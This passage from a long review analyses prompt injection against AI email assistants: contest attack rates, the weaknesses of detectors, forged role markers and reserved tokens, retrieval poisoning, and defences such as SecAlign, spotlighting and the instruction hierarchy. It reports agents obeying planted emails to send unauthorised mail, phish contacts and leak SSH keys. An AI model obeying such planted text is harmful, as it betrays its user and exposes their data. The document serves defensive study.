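The contest's target models were already modest when it began and are now several generations old, so Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks unchanged on newer models. They counted every unauthorised use of the email tool as a success. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 set to reason at length. They succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist injection, although the attack success rate against it on earlier benchmarks was below 5%. For GPT-5, the rate on earlier benchmarks that test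 agents was at most 0.2%.

The gap between the contest emails and those benchmarks suggests that a model can learn to resist a handful of templates and still follow a request that a person has written to sound natural. The attacks also worked beyond email. GPT-4o followed 28% of those changed slightly to ask it to upload a file, and 45% of those changed slightly to ask it to delete calendar entries.

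The organisers also tested whether the attack methods found in the contest would work in new emails. They had GPT-5.4 sort the successful second-phase attacks into families and write 500 new attack emails. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and 10 on GPT-5.2 (2%). Nobody revised the failures or tuned the emails to either model, so these rates are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Both models now have successors, for which the contest provides no figures.

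### What newer small detectors add

Developers have released many small detectors since the contest. Their published scores are often excellent, but most come from test data that resembles the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this resemblance raises scores, using probes trained on 18 collections of attacks and harmless text. The measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same collections. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left a whole collection out of training and tested on that collection.

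The drop can be much larger on a single collection. When the probe was trained without the LLMail-Inject emails, its accuracy on them was 71% or 29%, depending on the word at which it read the model's activity. Fomin also notes that TaskTracker's original evaluation held back types of attack but not whole collections. The LLMail-Inject contest partly makes up for this, because participants wrote their emails long after TaskTracker's developers had assembled the training data.

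Detection can also get worse when the attackers change, as it can when the data change. Hashmi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which contest emails would trigger the tool. They scored it by F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged emails that were flagged correctly. The classifier scored 0.527 on a random sample of the same emails, but only 0.077 when it was trained on the first phase of the contest and tested on the second. In a sample of its mistakes in predicting which second-phase emails would fully succeed, 44% were missed attacks, many of them written like routine meeting confirmations.

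*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) has the broadest comparison, covering fifteen small detectors and two LLM judges on three test suites. AgentDojo contains simulated office and banking tasks, τ-bench contains customer service records from a simulated retailer and airline, and BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. To get text that was certainly harmless, Liu ran the tools in AgentDojo and τ-bench without any attack and recorded what they returned.

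The first column below shows the percentage of harmless AgentDojo output that each detector flagged at its normal setting. The other columns show the percentage of attacks it caught after Liu adjusted its threshold to allow a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless output flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
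| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Judge using Llama-3.1-8B | | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

PIGuard scores best on BIPIA, but it catches almost no attacks on AgentDojo and would interrupt 60% of AgentDojo's tasks with false alarms. In one false alarm, it gave the highest possible score to a message saying only that a password had been updated. Its training data included more than a thousand complete BIPIA examples. The data also included most of the attack sentences in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those sentences no more often than ones it wasn't trained on. Liu concludes that a detector works on text laid out like its training examples, whether or not those examples included the attack.

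Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on instructions planted in documents and tool output, is an improvement, since it scored highest on both agent suites without training on either. But it caught only 37.7% of the attacks in BIPIA, the suite that hides instructions in full emails. Injected tasks unrelated to the user's request were especially hard to catch, and apart from PIGuard, no detector or judge found more than 39% of them.

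Two other studies also found that detectors miss many attacks. The classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) caught 65.7% of attacks, and in repeated runs every attack it missed was of a type absent from its training data. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that an LLM judge was best at ranking attacks above harmless text, but no detector caught more than 12.5% of the attacks when false positives were held to 1%. The study concludes that none of the detectors was fit to block messages automatically.

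Judges vary as much as classifiers do. The judge in the contest had instructions written for business email and was allowed more false alarms, while Liu used two small models with one short prompt. Hashmi and colleagues compared their detector, which combines simple statistics with rules, against a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini. With false positives on NotInject held to about 2%, the judge caught 75% of attacks in an Nvidia collection, while their detector caught 2%. Their detector did better on BIPIA and can run locally without calling a language model for each email.

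A more promising approach shows a small detector both the user's request and the retrieved text. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a model of about half a billion parameters this way. It caught 99.4% of attacks with 2.6% false positives. Rai also built 120 pairs of documents in which the same sentence was harmless in one and an attack in the other, a case similar to legitimate instructions in email. The detector judged both documents correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for a widely used classifier and 17.5% for a keyword filter.

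These results are for invented examples made by the same process as the training data, and a quarter of the pairs still defeated the detector. It also takes about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per request, which Dana would notice if it checked several emails in a row. Anyone choosing a small detector should try it on their own assistant's mail and tool output before relying on a published score.

### An argument that the problem may be permanent

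Better training data might close some of these gaps. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that part of the problem would remain even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly. They start from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's privacy theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting. For example, the same diagnosis may properly go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

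Their argument rests on three premises. Whether an assistant should act depends on context, such as who asked and what the user has agreed to. The assistant learns some of that context from claims it cannot check. An attacker can write claims that look just like those in a legitimate case. From these premises, they conclude that an assistant acting alone must sometimes either obey an attacker or refuse a proper request.

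Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated pairs of nearly identical business emails. In each pair, one email falsely implied that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other invited a reply that the user had authorised. Both used the same vocabulary, so a detector could not rely on suspicious words. The researchers report that existing classifiers could not detect the false claims.

The assistants themselves did well at first, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 sending an unauthorised email in only 0.67% of cases. An automated attacker then revised the emails in response to feedback, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, and succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Without further changes, the revised emails worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. They exploited the assistant's inability to verify whether words attributed to its user really came from the user.

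The assistant in these tests had instructions to send emails directly when that seemed appropriate and not to ask the user first. The results therefore apply to a fully autonomous assistant, and are much weaker evidence about one that prepares a draft and waits for approval.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The paper's appendix contains a short proof. Suppose an email says that Dana agreed by phone to release the draft lease. In one possible situation, $w^+$, she did agree. In another, $w^-$, an attacker made it up. If the assistant has no way to check, it observes exactly the same thing, $o$, in both situations, and so it must send the lease with the same probability $p$ in both. Its two possible errors then add up to one:

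$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{sends in } w^-}+\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses in } w^+}=1$$

An assistant that complies with 10% of such emails obeys 10% of the false ones and refuses 90% of the true ones. For any compliance rate $p$, at least one of these two errors has a probability of at least one half.

The proof is correct, but its result applies only where such indistinguishable pairs exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the theorem does not show that they exist in every deployment. They expect the pairs to persist because an attacker can invent any context, while each method of verification covers only some claims.

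That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because a defender only has to verify whether Dana approved the action, not every story an attacker might tell. If the mail software requires her approval before sending anything to a new recipient, the invented phone call no longer matters. According to the appendix itself, a trusted check of this sort removes the ambiguity. The check makes an autonomous assistant less convenient for Dana, and it fails if she approves messages without reading them.

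The theorem also doesn't show how much inconvenience a strict policy would cause. An assistant could refuse to act on any permission that arrives in someone else's email. This would hinder Dana only when the permission was genuine, and she could then confirm it to the assistant herself. That seems a small inconvenience for an action as serious as releasing a contract.

People face the same limit. A human secretary who cannot reach Dana has the same choice to make, and fraudsters have long taken advantage of it. This argument, unlike David C's, does not depend on how language models process text. A new kind of model might overcome David C's objection, but it would still need some way to check what strangers tell it. This argument is therefore convincing for assistants that act alone on claims they cannot check, but it does not show that every assistant must remain vulnerable.

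### Checking the context as well as the text

In some of the same experiments, which involved no attacker, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave assistants 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests, one that the user had authorised and one that involved writing to an outsider without approval. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Dana's employer could easily add a similar rule to the system instructions, though an attacker may find a way round a rule that only the model enforces.

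A record of past requests also helped. In another test, users let a colleague give the assistant certain kinds of work without saying what was off limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond the permission when it had no history, and 7.0% when it had seen earlier, legitimate requests. The improvement was smaller for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%. However, an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges may shape what the assistant treats as normal.

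Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest detecting attacks by determining whether an instruction is meant for the user or the assistant, which actions fit the current task, and whether the user asked for the action, rather than by searching for suspicious wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose adding a layer of ordinary software that checks claims against evidence, for example by verifying a sender's identity cryptographically, consulting company records or asking the user. They also propose training models on pairs of situations that look alike but differ in what the user has authorised.

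There is some evidence that these questions help a detector. Hashmi and colleagues added features that compare the user's request with what the email asks for, and the average F1 score across five test sets rose from 0.348 to 0.406 under a strict limit on false alarms. This modest gain is about the size of the variation between their runs. They also argue that software can judge a tool call's recipient and content more reliably than it can predict from an email whether a call will happen. Their score for predicting whether the recipient would match the attacker's target stayed at 0.939 on second-phase attacks. However, most calls in the contest went to that target, and the corresponding AUC was only 0.625, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

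*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) later restated this argument and tested a check at the service that receives an assistant's request, so that the decision no longer rests with the model that read the attacker's text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) doesn't reply to the argument directly, but takes the related view that one of the most reliable places to stop an attack is between a model accepting a planted order and having the authority to carry it out. On that view, if Dana's assistant believes a false claim about the lease, the software that sends her mail can still block the resulting request.

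## Text that imitates the system's own formatting

The invented phone call in the last section falsely attributed words to Dana in ordinary prose. An attacker can do the same with formatting, by imitating the role markers the software uses to separate speakers. If the imitation works, the model treats the attacker's order as coming from Dana or the system.

### How a model receives the speaker's identity

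The software behind a chat model starts with a list of messages, each with a role and some text. A chat template joins them into one string, with role markers around each message. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens and replaces each token with a number. The model receives only these numbers, so the markers are its only explicit sign of where the user's question ends and a stranger's email begins.

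Many role markers are reserved tokens, each with its own number and learned vector. Each also has a written form, a short string that anyone can type. If a stranger's email contains that string, the tokenizer may convert it into the reserved token, which puts a real role marker in the email, or split it into ordinary fragments, depending on its settings. The text looks the same in a log either way. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, converts such strings in tool results into reserved tokens.

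The published attacks imitate different parts of a conversation. Some forge a new message from the user or the system, or a whole exchange in which the user appears to approve the attacker's request. Others forge a tool's result, or an answer such as a finished summary, so that the model treats Dana's request as complete and looks for the next one. Some forge a policy notice saying that the assistant's rules have changed. Others forge only a closing delimiter, so that the untrusted text seems to have ended and whatever follows looks trustworthy.

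### How much forged formatting adds

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured the effect by giving models the same planted instructions once as plain text and once inside forged role markers. It used two test suites, AgentDojo and the older InjecAgent. In InjecAgent, the model reads one poisoned tool result, and the attack succeeds if the model then calls the attacker's tool. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for the six open-weight models tested, each attacked with its own role markers.

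| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, forged | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| Average | 15.1 | 45.9 | 5.2 | 32.1 |

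Forging the markers raised the rate for every model, though barely for Grok-2 on InjecAgent. The researchers suggest that Grok-2's own markers separate the roles only weakly, so imitating them gives injected text little authority. A forged conversation leading up to the request worked even better on InjecAgent, succeeding 52.3% of the time on average, compared with about 8% for the same conversation in plain text. The attacks also disrupted the user's own work. Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of AgentDojo's tasks correctly under the plain attack and 35.0% under the forged one.

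These AgentDojo figures cover messaging, travel and banking but not the office workspace, the environment most like Dana's. Newer models have also replaced all the ones tested.

Companies that sell closed models usually keep their chat templates secret, but this gave limited protection against attacks that borrowed markers from the same company's open-weight models. On AgentDojo, markers from OpenAI's gpt-oss raised attack success against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and markers from Grok-2 raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Markers from Google's Gemma had much less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising attack success from 8.2% to 10.3%.

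Attackers can use an automated search to find forgeries that work better than copies of a known format. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method had an average success rate of 79.8% on AgentDojo against seven closed models, compared with 38.5% for the *ChatInject* method. The researchers also tested 942 commercial agents and found about 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed. In one case, text on a public web page gave them full control of the cloud desktop an agent was working on.

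Deng and colleagues found that newer models were often easier to mislead this way, with GPT-4.1 consistently more vulnerable than GPT-4o. They attribute this to newer models following instructions more closely, including forged ones. They compared too few pairs of models to establish a general trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that an upgrade will fix the problem.

### Whether the marker or the style has the effect

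Removing markers from incoming text helps only if models rely on them to identify who is speaking. If a model relies on the style of the text instead, an attack can work without markers.

Experiments by Ye and colleagues on relabelled conversations suggest that style matters a great deal. In a sample conversation about gardening, their classifier gave the model's written reasoning an average "own reasoning" reading of 85%. The reading was still 83% after they removed every role marker, and 85% after they labelled the whole conversation as user text.

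They then exploited this weakness by planting text written in the style of a model's own reasoning, which models tend to act on without questioning. In their web page test, an ordinary planted command made most models leak a file in at most 2% of attempts, although one small model did so in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. In a separate test with harmful requests typed by a user, rewording the forged reasoning while keeping its argument cut success from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

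Zhan and colleagues isolated the marker's effect instead. They gave models pairs of prompts with exactly the same characters. In one version, the forged markers reached the model as reserved tokens, and in the other as ordinary fragments. Splitting a marker also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, so they added a control that kept the reserved tokens and split other words to reach the same length. The marker's contribution is the difference between the two attack success rates (ASR):

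$$\Delta=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reserved, same length}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{split}}$$

The extra length made almost no difference. The next table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in 400 InjecAgent cases where the attacker wanted the model to take a harmful action.

| Model | Reserved tokens | Same characters, split | Roles named in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 39.7 | 51.6 |
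| GLM-4.5 | 71.5 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0 | 26.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8 | 75.3 | 20.4 |

On the first three models, the reserved token accounted for most of the attack's effect. On two of them, splitting the markers made the forgery less effective than plain words. Qwen3-8B could instead recognise the marker from its spelling, and changing the case of a single letter in each marker made the attack 39 percentage points less effective on that model. Qwen3-8B also seems to have used reasoning to identify the forged speaker, since $\Delta$ rose from 8 to 50 points when the researchers suppressed its reasoning.

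These results appear to contradict Deng and colleagues, who split markers on Qwen3-8B and saw the probability of the attacker's tool call fall only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of measure. The earlier study used cases where the probability was already close to its maximum and had little room to fall. When Zhan and colleagues split the markers in the same way but counted completed attacks, the success rate on the same model fell by 54 percentage points.

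The findings on style and markers are compatible, because an email can still sound like Dana despite a genuine marker around it, and a forged marker inside it can add a great deal of authority. Removing reserved tokens is therefore worthwhile, but it does not stop attacks that depend on style. The benefit may be smaller in realistic work, since $\Delta$ was only 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B on complete AgentDojo tasks.

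### Keeping reserved tokens out of retrieved text

A filter can search incoming text for known markers and delete them, but this is easy to evade. Chang, Jun and Lee found that forgeries with small spelling changes, which an exact-match filter would miss, still worked better than plain text. A filter that removed tags from tool results lowered the success rate of the forgeries that Deng and colleagues found by search only from 76.0% to 74.0% on GPT-4.1, and from 55.8% to 50.0% on Qwen-Flash.

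A better method leaves the text alone and changes how the tokenizer handles it. Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open-weight models, provides an option that encodes special tokens as ordinary fragments. This corresponds to the split condition in the tests on identical text, so it would have cut attack success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four models. It should have little effect on usefulness, because an email that legitimately quotes a marker keeps the same characters.

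The option covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares as special. Markers for tool calls and tool results often lack that label, so the tokenizer still converts them into single tokens. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found this gap in 33 of 67 distinct configurations, which covered 255 of the models. Forgeries using only the unprotected markers gained 9.4 to 19.9 points from them. The researchers warn that two intuitive ways of extending the option fail without an error message, and describe an encoder that avoids both faults.

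Re-encoding stops the standard forgery, but an attacker who tests alternative spellings on a copy of the model can regain most of the success that the defence removes. The researchers tried between 115 and 133 spellings per model, chose the best on one set of cases and tested it on another. On Llama-3.1-8B it succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an attack on the undefended model. On GLM-4.5 the figures were 70.4% and 72.0%. On three of the four models, the best spelling used ordinary tokens whose vectors lie close to those of the reserved tokens.

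Anyone running an open-weight model can check the defence by inspecting the token numbers, since the text in a log looks the same whether or not the defence is working. Customers of a hosted model usually send text and cannot see how the provider encodes it, but they can make sure their software submits retrieved mail as a tool result. If the software pastes the mail into the user's message instead, even a well-built template will label it as Dana's.

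### Passing on only the fields a task needs

Much of what a tool returns is irrelevant to the task. If Dana asks the assistant to email the landlord's agent, it needs an address from the contact record, but the tool may also return a notes field filled in by an outsider. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, tested a defence that discards the irrelevant data. Before each tool call, a language model generates a description of the expected data, including its format and limits. After the call, a model extracts only the data that fits this description, and the assistant never receives the original result.

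That works for an address or a date but not for a summary, which needs the full text of an email. For such cases, a second check shows the text to a model and detects whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the passage that prompted the call.

The table shows the combined defence on AgentDojo, in per cent. Attack success is for the strongest of the three attacks they tried.

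| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with parsing | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9 | 48.5 | 26.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.5 | 28.9 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5 | 45.4 | 29.8 | 0.1 |

The protection is strong, but few users would accept an assistant that fails at nearly half the tasks it could do before. The second check causes much of the loss, because it sometimes flags ordinary data as a command. With extraction alone, Qwen3-32B completed 63.9% of its tasks. In the same setup, gpt-oss-120b completed 54.6% of its tasks, and 4.5% of attacks succeeded.

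The attacks in this test were fixed, and none imitated a model's own markers. A language model does the extraction, so it has to read the attacker's text and could be misled by it. Where a tool already returns separate fields, ordinary code can select the right one without that risk. Even perfect extraction would pass on a false value in the right format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a payment meant for a doctor goes to an attacker because the search result contains a planted email address.

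### Marking untrusted text with spotlighting

When the assistant needs the whole email, developers can try to make its origin more obvious. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this in three ways. With delimiters, developers mark where the untrusted text starts and ends, and instruct the model not to obey anything in between. Data marking inserts a symbol throughout the text. Encoding converts the text into a form that the model can decode but that looks nothing like an instruction.

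Delimiters are weak against imitated formatting, because a forged closing delimiter makes the rest of an email appear to be outside the boundary. Data marking should be harder to escape, since the software would mark the forged delimiter along with the rest of the text. Encoding would also keep the text of a role marker from reaching the tokenizer intact, but it requires a model that can decode long passages accurately, and the model may still follow an instruction after decoding it.

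Recent tests of defences against forged formatting have mostly used delimiters, with poor results. The forgeries that Deng and colleagues found by search worked on GPT-4.1 in 76.6% of cases with delimiters and 76.0% without. Chang, Jun and Lee tested delimiters, a warning in the prompt, and repetition of the user's request. Forged attacks on models with these defences still succeeded more often than plain attacks on models without them.

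Delimiters also did little against the plain-text attacks that Yu and colleagues used. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 26.5% to 23.3% on gpt-oss-120b, from 22.2% to 13.2% on Llama-3.1-70B, and from 29.8% to 25.1% on Qwen3-32B. Delimiters barely reduced the models' usefulness, and gpt-oss-120b completed more tasks with them. They are therefore worth keeping, but the evidence does not justify relying on them. The case for using data marking and encoding against forged formatting rests more on how they work than on recent measurements.

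### Training a model to use a separate data channel

Developers can train the model to respect boundaries instead of reminding it about them in each prompt. StruQ, a method from the University of California, Berkeley, gives untrusted data its own type of message and trains the model to follow instructions only from the other types. SecAlign builds on this by training on pairs of answers. Given a request and data containing a planted instruction, the model learns to prefer an answer to the request over an answer to the planted instruction.

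Let $r_w$ be the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the desired answer, and $r_l$ the same factor for the undesired answer. The quantity to minimise is

$$\text{loss}=\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly changes from the original model affect the loss. At the start of training nothing has changed, so both factors are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the desired answer while halving that of the undesired one, the fraction becomes 1/4 and the loss falls to $\ln 1.25$, or about 0.22.

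SecAlign's developers had reported almost no loss of usefulness. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a larger model and harder tasks, and found a severe loss. SecAlign always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model then returned nothing.

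Meta SecAlign corrects this by placing about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. It also takes its example answers from the original model, not from an old dataset, so that training changes the model's style as little as possible. A tenth of the training examples contain a forged answer followed by a new instruction, which gives the model practice with imitated turns. The results for Llama-3.3-70B follow, in per cent, including those for WASP, a test of web browsing.

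| Measure | Original model | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| WASP tasks completed | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent attack success | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Success of attacks optimised against the model | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

The jump in completed AgentDojo tasks is specific to this model, which had often failed to produce a usable tool call or had repeated calls in a loop. The results for Qwen3.6-27B are more typical. The success rate of attacks against it on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 89.7% to 87.6%. The method adds no computation when the trained model runs, but applying it requires access to the model's weights.

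Chen and colleagues tested whether training a model to ignore instructions in data makes it worse at handling emails full of requests. They asked models to reword sentences that were commands. Meta SecAlign, which had this training, reworded 78.9% of them correctly, compared with 19.8% for the original Llama model. An assistant that reports what colleagues have asked Dana to do needs this ability.

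The last row of the table is the most important for a targeted organisation. Those attacks used full access to the model's internals. Most criminals don't have that access to a closed system, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Many of the LLMail-Inject emails also worked on Meta SecAlign without that access. Chen and colleagues write that the problem is not solved, and they trained and tested the models without step-by-step reasoning, which most current assistants use.

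The method also assumes that the surrounding software keeps text in its assigned channel. Training and careful encoding therefore complement each other, because training a model to ignore orders in data doesn't teach it to ignore orders that follow a real marker for a trusted speaker.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

OpenAI researchers introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 to tell a model what to do when its instructions conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the current order at OpenAI as system, developer, user and then tool. They define it by narrowing a set of acceptable answers. Let $A_0$ contain every possible answer, and let $S_i$ contain the answers that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting from the top. Each role in turn narrows the set:

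$$A_i=A_{i-1}\cap S_i$$

If that would leave no answers at all, the model ignores the conflicting instructions and $A_i$ stays the same as $A_{i-1}$.

When instructions conflict, a model that ranks its sources follows the higher-ranked one. If the developer forbids sending documents outside the company, the model ignores a retrieved email with an instruction to forward the draft lease to an outside address. But if the instruction is to send a copy to a colleague, it conflicts with nothing ranked higher, and the ranking rule taken literally would let the assistant comply. A mailbox assistant therefore also needs a rule that retrieved text has no authority to start an action, which training on a separate data channel is meant to teach.

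Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which a lower-ranked message tried to make the model break a higher-ranked rule. A program could check each answer, and another model kept producing new attacks as GPT-5-Mini improved. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score on OpenAI's internal set of stored prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%, but the score on a public test suite rose only from 88% to 91%. The model also became more resistant to forged system messages that it had not seen in training.

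The gain came with modest declines on two other measures. Graders preferred the model's answers to those of an older model, o1, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and a score for how well users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its results in science and mathematics did not fall. The researchers had included harmless requests that look forbidden because the model refused too often without them.

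They also paid 127 people to attack the models, offering a bonus for success and letting them revise each attempt. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the model checked each answer for violations, their success rate fell to 7.1%. The tasks included protecting a password and avoiding banned words, so the percentages do not carry over directly to email. An attacking model trained against the new version became steadily more successful, though the checker slowed its progress.

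Developers continue to add imitation notices to this kind of training. The attack examples in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) include fake system updates as well as instructions placed at the start, middle or end of tool results. More examples should help with familiar forgeries, but a model can apply a hierarchy correctly only if it identifies where each passage came from. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss-120b followed 0.3% of plain injections but 51.4% of those inside forged markers.

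## Text written to be retrieved or ranked first

Planted orders and forged role markers can affect the model only if the text containing them reaches it. Dana's mailbox may hold tens of thousands of items, and the retriever passes on five. An attacker therefore has reason to write text that the retriever will select and that will also influence the model.

The retriever only compares vectors and cannot follow instructions, so an attacker can influence it only through an email's content. A reranker built on a language model reads the candidates as text, so the attacker can also include an instruction to rank the email first. Both methods work on the final answer too: the attacker can include an instruction to recommend a certain supplier, or a false figure that the assistant repeats as fact.

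### How often the retriever returns a planted text

Chang and colleagues tested the retriever on 11 public document collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million items each. They took 100 questions from each collection, planted one hostile text per question, and checked whether it was among the five items the retriever returned. The hostile text was a blunt order to give a fixed answer, and the retriever never returned it in that form from any collection.

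The researchers then used an automated search to choose a few words to add to the text that would bring its vector closer to the question's. With these words added, the retriever returned the text almost every time on most of the collections. The attack was weakest on MS MARCO, a set of web search passages, and ArguAna, a set of arguments, but adding more words typically raised the retrieval rate above 80% there too.

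The result for plain text offers only limited reassurance, because the planted order was unrelated to the questions. A stranger who emails Dana about the Leeds lease has already written something relevant. When Chang and colleagues moved to a real mailbox, a much cruder way of matching the question put the hostile email in the top five every time in four of their five attacks on GPT-4o. Retrieval is a much smaller obstacle for an attacker who knows what Dana is likely to ask than for one who sends an order at random.

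For the optimised attack, the attacker must also guess the question and be able to query the embedding model. The queries cost as little as 21 cents per question with a commercial provider. Text optimised for one embedding model often failed on another. In one pairing, the retriever returned it only 10% of the time, although text optimised with a different model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

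The size of a collection made no visible difference, so a large archive gives no protection by itself. Competition for the top five places mattered more. Chang and colleagues measured it by the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine item, which the planted text has to beat. That score averaged about 0.64 on a medical collection where every attack worked. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack worked and 0.82 for those where it failed. This supports the expectation that Dana is most exposed on subjects she has barely discussed.

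A better embedding model did not help either. The attack nearly always succeeded with each of the eight models the researchers compared, both open and commercial. The comparison used only one collection, of financial questions, but nothing in the results suggests that an upgrade would solve the problem.

### From one retrieved email to stolen keys

Chang and colleagues then tested the attack from end to end on one Enron employee's mailbox. They generated ten questions the employee might ask and planted one malicious email for each. The assistant often reworded the question before searching, but the retriever still returned the optimised email nearly every time.

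In the most serious attack, the email led a system of several cooperating GPT-4o agents to run a script that sent out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. This worked in 80% of trials. When a single GPT-4o agent handled the whole task, the same kind of attack succeeded only 2% to 4% of the time. The researchers suggest that the multi-agent system was more vulnerable because the agent running the code never saw the email or the user's question, and treated the agent that sent the code as trustworthy.

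The 80% figure therefore describes one design with a model that is several generations old. But the single agent was not safe in general. When an optimised planted email told it to send a phishing link to all the user's contacts, it did so in 92% to 98% of trials.

The researchers also tried defences at the retrieval stage. Rewording the user's question, so that it no longer matched the one the attacker had prepared for, lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections. This drop disappeared when the attacker prepared for several wordings at once. Masking random words in the stored text had a negligible effect.

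The third defence was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. If the model gives the $i$-th of $n$ tokens the probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A text has higher perplexity when its tokens are less probable. If each token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Optimised text tends to read oddly, and the planted texts at first had higher perplexity than the genuine documents. A simple change by the attacker brought their perplexity below that of the genuine documents without making the attack less effective.

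Chang and colleagues did not test rerankers or systems that combine vector search with keyword search. Many companies use both, so the retrieval rates may not hold for their systems. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) examines poisoning attacks on systems with a reranker.

### False facts that need no instruction

In *PoisonedRAG* (February 2024), the best-known early study of planted content, Zou, Geng and colleagues chose questions and false answers, then added texts supporting those answers to a document store. For example, a planted text might make the system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. With five such texts per question in a store of about 2.7 million, the system gave the chosen false answer 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The attacker could not read the store, query the language model or, in this version, access the retriever.

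Five planted texts can fill all five places in the context, so the model may receive no genuine evidence. The attack is weaker with fewer texts. When Chang and colleagues ran the same method with one planted text and an older Llama model, it succeeded 58% of the time. However, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a single text per question can outperform earlier attacks, so an attacker may not need to plant many.

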